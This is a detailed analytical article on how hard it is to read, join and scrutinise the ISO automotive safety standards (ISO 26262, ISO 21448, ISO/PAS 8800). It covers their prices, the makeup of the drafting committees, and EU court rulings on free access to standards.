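# Criticisms of access, participation and transparency in the ISO safety standards for cars and AI

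## What are these standards, and what does it take to read them?

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are technical documents that carmakers and their suppliers use to argue that a vehicle's electronics, driver assistance and artificial intelligence are safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes all three. Its members, such as DIN in Germany and SIS in Sweden, send experts to the drafting groups, vote on the drafts and sell the finished texts.

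Critics object that the public has to pay to read such standards, that industry dominates the drafting, and that outsiders can hardly check whether a company has followed them. Much of this criticism concerns ISO or European standards in general, so it takes care to work out how much applies to cars. The complaint about access depends on what the documents contain, what they cost, and how much of them anyone can read for free.

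### What the documents cover

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a steering controller that locks up because a memory chip has failed. The series adapts IEC 61508, an older cross-industry standard, to road vehicles (ISO, 2018, introduction to the vocabulary part). It has twelve parts. Part 3 covers the concept phase, in which engineers identify and grade the hazards a system could cause. Part 4 covers the system as a whole, part 5 the hardware and part 6 the software, while parts 11 and 12 adapt the rest to semiconductors and motorcycles. The requirements are detailed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), for example, has requirements for software architecture, for designing and verifying individual units, for integrating them and for testing the result.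 Some requirements in the series are technical, while others concern process, and a company meets those by showing that it is organised to do this kind of work. The series does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing in it has broken.

ISO 21448 addresses that gap. It deals with safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which means avoiding hazards that arise although nothing has failed, for example when a sensor misreads a scene. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) traces such hazards to incomplete or inadequate specifications and to components that perform less well than the situation requires. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, including emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1 to level 5. It excludes airbags and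 stability control because engineers already have well-trusted methods for those. It covers foreseeable misuse by the driver but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both older documents to the parts of a car that use AI, mainly machine learning. Adapted clauses of ISO 26262 apply when an AI component malfunctions, and concepts from ISO 21448 apply when it works as built but still gives a poor output. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO says in the introduction that cars use AI in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would bring the remaining risk to an acceptably low level. The document focuses instead on principles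 for a "project-specific assurance argument", meaning a structured case, with evidence, that the AI elements in a particular system are safe enough.

### Three labels that are easy to confuse

PAS stands for publicly available specification, an ISO document type that needs less consensus than a full International Standard. The name can mislead, because "publicly available" here usually means that the public can buy the document. A PAS can become an International Standard, as SOTIF did. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was a 54-page PAS. ISO began to withdraw it in June 2022, the same month it published the 181-page International Standard.

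A national adoption is an ISO text that a national body has issued under its own number. SIS's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2025) is the Swedish adoption of ISO/PAS 8800, and the label "IDT" means its text is identical to ISO's. Adoption changes the cover and sometimes the price, but it does not make the text law.

A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Kanevskaia (2024) explains how this works in *Is it really all about the money?* One of three private European standards organisations drafts the text, and the Commission publishes a reference to it, but not the text itself, in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may prove compliance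 in other ways, but most prefer this one. An ISO document does not become a harmonised standard just because a national body sells or adopts it. For instance, the Estonian standards body's entry for ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety -- Part 4* (2018) lists "None" under related directives and regulations.

### What the full set costs

ISO sells each document separately. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018) costs CHF 227 for 90 pages, and Part 6 costs CHF 225 for 57. ISO 21448 (181 pages) and ISO/PAS 8800 (172 pages) cost CHF 227 each. The four documents cost CHF 906 in total.

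Most of the other ISO prices can be estimated from German ones. For each of the three documents whose ISO and German prices are both known, DIN and its sales arm, DIN Media, charge about €1.145 for every franc on ISO's list. Dividing the other German prices by 1.145 gives the approximate figures below.

| Document | ISO price | German price |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-1, vocabulary | about CHF 67 | €76.70 |
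| ISO 26262-2, management | about CHF 196 | €224.40 |
| ISO 26262-3, concept phase | about CHF 179 | €204.90 |
| ISO 26262-5, hardware | CHF 227 | about €260 |
| ISO 26262-6, software | CHF 225 | €257.60 |
| ISO 26262-11, semiconductors | about CHF 227 | €259.90 |
| ISO 26262-12, motorcycles | about CHF 177 | €202.60 |
| ISO 21448, SOTIF | CHF 227 | €259.90 |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI | CHF 227 | €259.90 |

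These nine documents cost roughly CHF 1,750 in total, not counting parts 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the price of each of those five falls between the lowest and highest in the table, all fourteen documents would cost between CHF 2,100 and CHF 2,900, probably nearer the top, since the vocabulary is the only cheap part. ISO offers 15% off when parts 1 to 10 are bought together, which would save CHF 180 to 300. In the United States, ANSI sells all twelve parts of *ISO 26262* as a package at 42% off list prices.

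Readers also have to pay again for each new edition. ISO marks both newer documents, and parts 5 and 6 of ISO 26262, as "to be revised", and drafting of a new ISO 26262-12 began in October 2024.

Prices vary considerably by seller. For ISO/PAS 8800, DIN charges €259.90 and SIS charges SEK 2,183 for the Swedish PDF, while an online reseller charges €389.76 for the British edition, about 50% more than DIN. The British edition has 186 pages to ISO's 172, but the extra pages are presumably front matter. Another reseller sells a British kit of ISO 26262, containing only parts 1 to 10, for €2,584.42. Buying both British products would cost €2,974.18, and the buyer would still lack ISO 21448 and the last two parts of ISO 26262.

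The oddest case is in Sweden, where SIS sells the same text at two prices. ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety -- Part 3* (2018) costs SEK 2,202. The Swedish adoption, SIS's *Road vehicles* (2018), is identical except for its number and costs SEK 1,250 on another page of the same shop. A buyer who does not know what a national adoption is could pay 76% more than necessary.

### What is free, and what a reader cannot check

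Much of the introductory material in these standards is free to read. ISO and most resellers print the scope in full. The free preview of ISO/PAS 8800 in the American standards institute's shop also has the foreword, the introduction and a contents list with three levels of headings. A contents list for ISO 21448 is online too. Part 1 of ISO 26262, the vocabulary, is sold like the rest, but many ISO definitions are free to look up on ISO's Online Browsing Platform, a public viewer that doubles as a terminology database. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), allowed others to reprint its definitions if they changed nothing, named the source and did not put them in a dictionary for sale. Reproducing anything else required written permission.

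The text of the clauses is behind a paywall. For example, the free pages of ISO/PAS 8800 show that clause 9.5.5 is headed "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", that it starts on page 54 and that the next clause starts on page 55. If a carmaker announces that its pedestrian detector met safety thresholds set in accordance with ISO/PAS 8800, a reader can confirm from these pages that the document has a clause on thresholds. The reader cannot tell whether the clause gives a number, a method for arriving at a number or a few points to consider, or whether it is a requirement or only advice. Clause 5, "Requirements for conformity", is also behind the paywall, so it costs CHF 227 to find out what a company must do before it can claim conformity.

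Page 54 probably doesn't contain a fixed pass mark, because ISO itself says that detailed requirements are not possible. Someone who bought the document might be disappointed. But people who haven't read it have to guess what it contains, and a company that exaggerates how much the standard requires of it gains when they guess wrong.

### The objection

The basic argument against selling the standards is that nobody can check a claim of compliance against a text they cannot read. The price affects people differently. A university researcher whose library subscribes to a standards database may pay nothing, while an independent researcher, or one whose library doesn't subscribe, pays the shop price. A journalist checking one sentence in a press release may not know which of fourteen documents to buy, and the contents lists are only of limited help. CHF 227 is small next to the cost of a lawsuit,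 but a crash victim has to work out whether there is a case before suing, when there is no lawyer or expert witness to buy the standard. Commercially, a small supplier is in the worst position, because it needs the whole set to work for a carmaker and has to buy again when ISO revises the standards.

The copyright notice in ISO/PAS 8800 forbids even buyers to reproduce any part of it, or to post it on the internet or an intranet, without written permission, unless implementing the standard requires this. The British PDF lets the buyer print one copy. Copyright law in many countries allows short quotations for criticism, which is enough to dispute a single sentence. A researcher who wanted to publish a clause-by-clause comparison between the standard and a company's safety argument would need to quote much more, and readers who wanted to check the comparison would each have to buy the standard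 too.

Kanevskaia, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, makes the best-known legal version of the objection, which is that harmonised standards are part of EU law and people should know the law they live under. Her argument concerns European harmonised standards, and the dispute behind it was about toys and chemicals. It does not address ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, and its claim about law does not automatically apply to them. The practical objection applies to them as much as to any other standards, because a safety claim that refers to an unread text is hard to check whether or not any law mentions the text.

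### Who would pay instead?

The standards bodies have a serious argument for charging, which is that someone has to fund the work. Committees need secretariats, editors, meetings and ballots, both in Geneva and in every country with a mirror committee, the national group that forms a country's position on a draft. Sales put much of that cost on the firms that use the documents for profit. For a carmaker, the CHF 2,900 price equals a few days of one engineer's time, and it is not obvious why taxpayers should cover it. If governments paid instead, the work would depend on public budgets and on ministries with their own views about their car industries. If participants paid, fees would rise, and the first to leave would be consumer groups, academics and small companies, which critics of industry dominance want on the committees.

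ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, is a working example of that last trade-off. It gives its standards away, and Kanevskaia notes that it can afford to partly because its members pay high fees. Kanevskaia expects that copying this model elsewhere would discourage non-commercial participants, who are already scarce. Small firms have the same worry. The day after the EU's highest court ruled in favour of free access to harmonised standards in March 2024, Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms in European standard-setting, stressed that the ruling "must not lead to negative impacts" on their part in standardisation work (SBS, 2024). Free access would save small firms money when they read standards, but it might make taking part in standardisation more expensive.

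Kanevskaia thinks the importance of sales revenue "may be largely overstated" and cites earlier research which found that CEN, the largest of the European organisations, gets only about 4.6% of its financing from selling harmonised standards. The European Commission also contributes to the European organisations' budgets, so they already depend partly on public money. These facts weaken the strongest version of the funding argument, but less than they appear to. Kanevskaia also points out that the national bodies sell harmonised standards and set the prices, and a body like DIN or SIS could lose much more than CEN. The 4.6% figure covers only one European organisation and one class of European documents. It is weak evidence about ISO, which is funded by its members' subscriptions as well as by sales, and even weaker evidence about three standards for cars.

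Those titles are a small share of the more than 25,000 standards ISO has published, and that may be the more telling point. The need to sell standards is a good reason not to give them all away, but a much weaker reason not to open the few on which public safety depends, unless those few are bestsellers. An obvious objection is that every campaigner has a few standards they want opened. The Swedish prices also weaken the sellers' case, because if SIS can offer part 3 for SEK 1,250, the SEK 2,202 on the other page is not simply what the work costs.

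A standard can be free to read without the standards body losing all its income from it. Kanevskaia reports that France and the Netherlands have bought out some standards that their national laws refer to, so the national body keeps its revenue and the public gets the text. A government that pays for a finished document also has less control over its content than one that funds the drafting. A cheaper option is to let people read standards on screen without downloading or copying them. Some American standards bodies do this. According to Kanevskaia, ISO does too for standards on artificial intelligence, but on ISO's page for ISO/PAS 8800, which is about artificial intelligence in cars, the free link leads to a sample. With read-only access, a journalist could look up page 54 but could not print it beside the carmaker's claim. Kanevskaia leaves open whether the campaigners who went to court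 over the toy standards would accept read-only access.

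## Who writes them, and who can check the work?

Even if the finished standards were free to read, readers would not know who chose the wording or what they rejected. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 all come from one ISO subcommittee, ISO/TC 22/SC 32, which covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Japan's standards body, JISC, runs the subcommittee's secretariat.

### From proposal to publication

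The document started as an ISO proposal, which the British standards body posted on a public web page with the scope, the purpose and a comment form. Under ISO's procedural rules, which are free to read, a proposal needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote. Four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to send experts. ISO registered the project on 10 September 2021. It does not publish the comments or how each country voted.

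Two weeks later, ISO (2021) submitted a paper on the project to GRVA, the UN group that prepares rules for automated and connected vehicles. GRVA noted the link with its own work on AI and agreed to hear updates. The paper is public, and it gave governments early notice of the project but no vote on it.

Working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", then drafted the text. National standards bodies and some partner organisations appoint the experts, who serve in a personal capacity and not as delegates of a country or firm. ISO charges them no fee, though some national bodies charge their committee members a yearly one. The time required is a greater burden, since this project ran for three years and three months. Employers usually pay for that time, which favours people whose employer wants something from the text. The public sees no working drafts or minutes from this phase.

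While the experts write, mirror committees in each country comment on the drafts. The German mirror committee for the ISO project belongs to DIN, which names a contact person at Behrenstraße 35 in Berlin. The VDA, the German car industry's association, has its head office at the same address. A consumer advocate in Germany who wants to join the committee therefore has to start by contacting someone in the VDA's building, though this doesn't prove that the VDA steers the committee's positions.

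The draft for the final vote is dated 6 August 2024. DIN listed it publicly, and a free preview of ISO's draft includes the full contents list. Anyone can see there that the clause on metrics and thresholds already had the number and heading it has in the published version, but not whether the countries changed the clause's text in the last round of comments.

A PAS passes by a simple majority of the subcommittee's participating countries that vote. A full International Standard needs two-thirds of those countries, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. It also normally goes through an enquiry, which a PAS skips, in which every ISO member can vote on a draft and many national bodies invite public comments. ISO has a reasonable excuse, because the PAS exists to publish guidance quickly in fields that are still changing, such as AI in cars. Still, the document with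 the newest and least settled content, published on 13 December 2024, went through the lightest procedure of the three.

According to the proposal, the document "shall not be restricted to specific AI/ML techniques", but the published version focuses primarily on machine learning. This change may well have been sensible, since most of the difficult systems in cars use machine learning. There is no public record of who argued for it or whether anyone objected.

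### What is known about the members

*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, attributes ISO/PAS 8800 to industry and academic experts from 17 countries but gives no breakdown. ISO lists the countries and partner organisations on the subcommittee, but it doesn't list the experts in the working groups behind any of the three standards, or their employers. Its public information therefore doesn't show what share of the seats carmakers, suppliers, consultancies and universities held, or whether a consumer body had one. Some experts mention their membership in a biography or a paper, but a list built from those would be incomplete and skewed towards experts who publicise their role.

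Country-level information is better. In 2022 JSAE, Japan's society of automotive engineers, published a table of the countries that take part in ISO's road vehicle committee and its subcommittees. It lists China and South Korea in all fifteen columns, Iran in three, and Singapore and Vietnam in one each. Participation is therefore uneven, but readers can tell little from a country's name about whether its expert works for a carmaker or a road safety charity.

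### Is there still a chance to join?

ISO decided to revise ISO/PAS 8800 (stage code 90.92) on 10 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's copy of ISO's entry. The copy also lists two preliminary projects as successors, PAS 8800-1 and PAS 8800-2, and marks both "abandon". Apparently someone planned to split the document in two and then dropped the plan. The copy lists no active project for a new edition.

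ISO/PAS 8800 can remain a PAS until December 2030 at the latest. ISO's rules give a PAS three years, with one extension of up to three more, after which ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. If ISO/PAS 8800 becomes an International Standard, as SOTIF did, the draft should go through the enquiry that the PAS skipped.

Working group 14 is meanwhile preparing a technical report, ISO/TR 25016, which DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Work began on 2 June 2026, and DIN has assigned the report to a dedicated German group on AI in cars. A technical report contains no requirements, but worked examples can shape how engineers read the requirements in other documents. Outsiders can't apply to ISO directly to take part. They usually ask their national standards body for a place on its mirror committee, which can then nominate them to the working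 group.

### Does industry dominate?

The best-documented version of this charge concerns JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC that writes harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, called the committee's work "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". None of its evidence concerns the car committees, but the replies to the complaint are the ones a defender of those committees would give.

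The European Commission answered the complaint by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry knowledge, and that private firms are the main users of the resulting specifications. The need for industry knowledge is probably even greater for cars, because the engineers who know how a camera system fails in low sun mostly work for the companies that build it. This justifies having many industry experts in the group, but not keeping their identities from the public. It also hardly applies to judgements such as how much remaining risk is acceptable, because a carmaker's engineer has no special authority on those.

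Another reply is that only countries vote, which does stop a company from outvoting everyone by sending more engineers. But each country's vote comes from its national mirror committee, so the question of balance also applies to some twenty of these committees, which are no more transparent. A multinational can also place staff on several of them. Whether carmakers do this for SC 32 is unknown.

ISO's consensus rule requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so a single determined consumer expert could hold up a bad clause. But the rule only protects interests that are present, and it protects them less if the objector can't afford to attend later meetings. Having academics present helps somewhat more, and UL Solutions confirms that they took part in ISO/PAS 8800. Universities can supply technical knowledge without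 having a product to sell, although industry funds some of the relevant research. Nobody has published how many academics took part.

The most I can conclude is that the structure makes industry dominance likely, though nobody can measure it because of the secrecy.

### What the European evidence adds

Outsiders have examined JTC 21, which works on AI, far more closely than the car committees. The Commission holds no official statistics on who JTC 21's members work for, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That counts against the charge, but a consultant who works mainly for one software company might well tick "independent". Corporate Europe Observatory has demanded, among other things, that consultants disclose their clients. The results are on a platform that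 requires a login, so the public can't check the categories.

Civil society has a real presence on the committee. About 200 people from 22 European countries, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small firms, registered for its Copenhagen meeting in November 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of ETUC, the trade union confederation. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has experts in all the working groups. Small Business Standards chairs the group responsible for risk management and quality management. EU grants help make this possible. They average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, and cover all their standards work.

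The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation rules found that such grants mostly offset these bodies' costs, and that their participation had grown. It also found that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, the way standards bodies run themselves and a shortage of skilled people. They find it particularly difficult to contribute to international standards. That finding covers all sectors, but it is the one in the evaluation most relevant to ISO's car committees.

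In *For a standardisation governance act* (BEUC, 2024), ANEC and the European consumer organisation BEUC ask for a system in which societal groups "are not only present but can have an impact". The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups, discussed the same subject at a hearing on 3 March 2026. EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) lists both speed and the inclusion of stakeholders as areas for improvement. A faster process might include more consumer groups, although people often treat speed and inclusion as conflicting goals. The evaluation found that long procedures are one of the things that keep these groups away.

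Confidentiality is the harder problem. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct commits participants who use information from outside the official minutes to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission, which had ordered the standards, for the experts' affiliations, officials answered that they had no documents showing them. The platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) nonetheless describes transparency as a key principle for standards organisations.

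A decent argument for some secrecy is that an engineer may concede a point against her employer's interest more readily if nobody will quote her. The Commission has also cited data protection and copyright as reasons to keep minutes private, as the European Ombudsman noted when she opened an inquiry into the complaint in September 2025. But the need for candour is only a reason to withhold who said what, not a list of names and employers.

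The Commission had about a dozen officials review all of JTC 21's draft AI standards in February 2025. They found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard that falls short. ISO's procedure gives no public authority that power over a car standard such as ISO/PAS 8800.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was working to include more of civil society. She also stressed that procedures for writing measures with a key role in EU law should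 be transparent, and made several suggestions.

Two days later, Anjinho announced the result in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline sounds firmer than the decision. In the summary, she encourages the Commission to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to open up, and either the Commission or those bodies could decline. In April, during the inquiry, Anjinho (2026) had asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more transparency. Her decision concerns AI standards under the AI Act and does not deal with ISO's car committees.

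### Would the EU's new rules bind ISO?

Current law does little to help the public here. Much of the "Transparency of standards" article in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) covers how standards bodies share drafts with one another and with the Commission.

The Commission proposed a replacement in October 2026. It would require the three European standards organisations, and other "designated" ones, to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by the Greek open-source organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for something similar. The lists' usefulness will depend on whether they name consultants' clients. The Commission also wants to cut the average time to make a standard from six years to four and make participation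 easier for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

Reactions so far have been positive, with reservations. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, called the proposal a welcome step. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), backed by small-firm associations, supports the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation for their members. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal.

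As described, the duty would not bind ISO, which is not one of the three European organisations. It could apply to ISO if the Commission designated it, but there is no sign of that for cars. The effect is less clear when CEN adopts an ISO text as a European standard, as it sometimes does. CEN would then presumably have to publish a list for the European version. If that list covered only the people who handled the adoption in Europe, it would leave out the working group that wrote the text.

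### A more open model: UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, including self-driving cars. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, is a non-profit organisation affiliated with UL Solutions. Anyone with a free account can read it on screen. It is also publicly known that Edge Case Research, a company co-founded by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman, wrote the first draft.

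The standards panel that votes on UL 4600 has members from declared interest categories, such as producers, users and government. The panel follows ANSI's rules for American national standards, which call for a balance of interests and normally limit any one category to a third of the votes on a safety standard. Outsiders can comment on drafts without joining the panel, and the publisher must answer objections in writing and tell objectors how to appeal.

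Industry can still be influential under these rules. Companies with an interest in self-driving cars may sit in several categories, and balancing the votes doesn't give consumer representatives the engineering staff that companies have. UL 4600 is also one standard with one publisher, while ISO has to keep the support of dozens of national bodies, each with its own rules and income from sales. But UL 4600 shows that a technical safety standard for vehicles doesn't have to be written in private. ISO could publish the employers of working group 14's members without changing the group's membership or how the countries vote.

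## Must a standard be free to read once EU law relies on it?

UL 4600 is free to read because its publisher chose to make it free. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has instead based free access on people's right to read the law, which includes some standards. The leading cases concern building stone, toys, nickel and cigarettes, not cars.

### How a voluntary standard became law

EU legislation describes harmonised standards as voluntary, and for a long time people regarded them as a form of self-regulation that courts should not review. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts how that changed in 2016 with James Elliott Construction. An Irish builder had bought crushed stone that damaged a new building, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice, which can interpret only EU law,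 to interpret the standard. The Court agreed, holding that the standard was "part of the law of the Union".

The Court accepted that private bodies write these documents, but it treated them as part of EU law because the Commission orders and supervises them, and because citing them in the Official Journal gives them legal effects through the presumption of conformity. Kanevskaia reads the 2012 Fra.bo judgment as raising a similar concern, that the presumption is too strong for firms to prove compliance in other ways. Neither case was about the price of a standard, but after James Elliott, national standards bodies were selling documents that were part of EU law.

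### The request for four standards

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two non-profit groups that campaign for free access to the law, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three dealt with toys, and the fourth described a test for nickel coming off coated objects and supported REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. The groups relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives people a right to see documents that EU institutions hold.

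The Commission refused. The regulation lets an institution withhold a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, including copyright, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The Commission said the standards were under copyright and that no public interest outweighed this. In July 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal.

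The groups appealed in case C-588/21 P. They disputed that CEN had any copyright in the standards, and argued that the public interest would outweigh it in any case. In June 2023, Advocate General Laila Medina gave the judges a non-binding opinion. Medina argued that harmonised standards count as acts of the EU because the Commission controls the process so closely, and that texts people need in order to know the law should not, in principle, have copyright protection. On 5 March 2024 the judges ruled for the groups, but on narrower grounds.

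*The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024), a commentary by Alexandru Soroiu on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, sets out the Court's reasoning. The Court started from the Commission's role. The Commission starts the drafting process, helps pay for it, sets the requirements and deadlines, and decides whether to publish the reference to the standard. Publishing the reference brings the standard into EU law.

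The Court then considered how the standards affect people. EU law sometimes directly requires a standard, as REACH does with the nickel test. The toy standards are formally voluntary, but the Court found that the presumption of conformity can make it "difficult, or even impossible" for a business to prove compliance in another way. Both kinds of standard therefore determine people's rights and obligations, and a buyer may need them to check whether a product is legal.

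The EU is founded on the rule of law, which requires free access to EU law, and on openness, which lets citizens hold decision-makers to account. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in releasing the four standards, set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal.

The weakest step in the Court's argument is from "hard to avoid" to "law". Many private documents, such as a dominant supplier's contract terms, are hard to avoid in business but are not legislation. The Commission's control has to distinguish the toy standards from these documents, so the Court's argument depends on both that control and the practical pressure to use the standards. It is much easier to argue that a standard is law when legislation itself prescribes it, whoever wrote it.

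### What the 2024 judgment left open

The Court decided that the Commission should have released four standards on request. It did not rule on whether CEN had copyright in them, because the public interest was enough to settle the case. It did not say whether the groups could repost the standards online, nor did it order the Commission to publish harmonised standards without a request.

Both sides said they had won. The applicants' lawyers announced that the case would "require a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews (2024). CEN and CENELEC replied that the judgment had not cast doubt on the copyright in harmonised standards, and that existing copyright rules could still limit how people reuse a document after its release. They have a good point about reuse, because Regulation 1049/2001, which the applicants had chosen to rely on, expressly leaves those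 rules intact.

Soroiu reads the judgment much more broadly, arguing that it requires the EU to publish harmonised standards in full in the Official Journal. She draws on a 2022 judgment about tobacco standards, in which the Court held that standards that EU legislation makes mandatory bind the general public only if the EU publishes them. The Court repeated this in its 2024 judgment and added that citizens need access in order to know their rights and obligations. Having to file a request is a burden that ordinary law does not place on citizens. Another commentator, Gérardy, would limit the publication rule to standards that legislation makes mandatory. Soroiu answers that the Court treated mandatory and nominally voluntary standards alike in 2024.

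Soroiu thinks the Court implicitly rejected CEN's position on copyright. If a standards body could still control how people copy and distribute the text, free access might be of little use. Soroiu also argues that by stressing the Commission's control, the Court implied that the standards belong to the EU institutions, as Medina had proposed.

This part of the Verfassungsblog commentary is less convincing. Courts routinely skip a question when another one decides the case, so it is risky to treat the skipped question as answered. Being able to read a standard for free is also valuable without the right to copy it freely. A parent who wants to know the rules for chemistry sets in a toy standard only has to read it. Public.Resource.Org, which republishes legal texts, also needs to copy it, and the judgment did not clearly establish a right to do so.

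After the judgment, national standards bodies set up online platforms for free access, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*. IBF sells machine safety compliance software to people who use such standards. CEN and CENELEC call their arrangement the "Access Solution". Through it, they give readers some access without conceding Soroiu's points on copyright or the Official Journal.

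### Can the EU give away ISO's texts?

Many harmonised standards are full or partial copies of documents by ISO or its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so these bodies, like CEN, have something to lose from free access. On 27 September 2024 the European Commission decided to release international standards, and ISO and IEC challenged that decision before the General Court in case T-631/24.

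ISO's standards differ from CEN's because the Commission doesn't order them and they are meant for the whole world. The 2024 reasoning about the Commission's control therefore applies poorly to ISO, but the reasoning about legal effects applies well enough, because a manufacturer is under the same pressure to follow a standard whether CEN or ISO wrote it.

ISO and IEC also have more sales at risk. If anyone can read an international standard for free in Europe, a buyer in Japan or Canada may wonder why the local standards body charges for it. When Medina's opinion came out, IBF Solutions had warned that if harmonised standards became free while ISO's stayed on sale, CEN could no longer adopt ISO texts as easily, and European and international standards might diverge. That would hurt exporters, who prefer to design a product once.

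### The cigarette case

The Court of Justice considered ISO standards in case C-155/24 on 21 April 2026. The EU's tobacco directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and it specifies ISO standards for measuring them. The EU never published those standards in the Official Journal.

In 2018, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the country's product safety authority to make sure filter cigarettes stayed within the limits. The authority refused and the foundation sued, which led to the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment on tobacco standards. The Rotterdam court then decided that the ISO method did not bind the foundation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Rotterdam court also found the method inconsistent with the directive, because the test does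 not take enough account of smokers blocking part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. The authority appealed, along with a government minister and several tobacco companies, including Philip Morris and British American Tobacco. The Dutch appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether the foundation could reject the ISO method as unpublished even though it had a copy.

The Court answered no, holding that people who have had access to the official text cannot use the lack of publication as a reason to have cigarettes measured in another way. But it set the condition that access to the standards themselves must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". These words are in the formal ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026), so they are more than a passing remark.

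The foundation won recognition of its right to read the ISO method, but lost its argument that the method could be set aside as unpublished, because it had already read it. Free access also does not correct a test that may understate what smokers inhale. Correcting it would require changing the directive or persuading the ISO committee that writes the test to revise it.

### Who gets access, and how?

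The words "general" and "non-discriminatory" suggest that everyone should get access, including companies, but the reasoning is a little narrower. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026) summarises it in terms of someone "such as the Foundation", who relies on an interest that the EU act protects and wants the authorities to check compliance. A standards body could argue that a manufacturer seeking a free copy is in a different position. That argument seems hard to reconcile with the word "general", but it matters financially because manufacturers buy most of the copies.

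As an example of what the guarantee means, the Court said that when such a person requests the text under Regulation 1049/2001, an overriding public interest favours disclosure and prevails over the standards body's intellectual property rights. It did not say that these requests are enough. An institution has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. Whether that counts as "effective" probably depends on what the reader needs, since a researcher can wait but a small firm with a product to launch may prefer to pay for the standard.

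The judgment also weakens Soroiu's case for publication in the Official Journal. The Court treated access and enforceability as separate questions, and it held the foundation to a text the EU had never published. If a free public collection existed, hardly anyone could claim to have lacked access, and the argument about the Official Journal would matter much less in practice.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as "confirming the current approach" and said that the Court had again avoided ruling on whether copyright exists. They are right about copyright. The Court referred to standards protected by intellectual property rights, which suggests that it thinks such rights are possible. But it can hardly have confirmed CEN's platforms, because the case was about ISO standards named in a directive and the Court did not examine those platforms.

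According to IBF Solutions, the two bodies also see no immediate duty to publish the tobacco standards in the Official Journal or to provide access through EU institutions. They consider either document requests or national adoptions of the ISO texts sufficient. The second route is doubtful because national bodies normally sell their adoptions, and a Swedish adoption that costs SEK 1,250 is not available "without charge". This route would work only if the adoption were also on a free platform.

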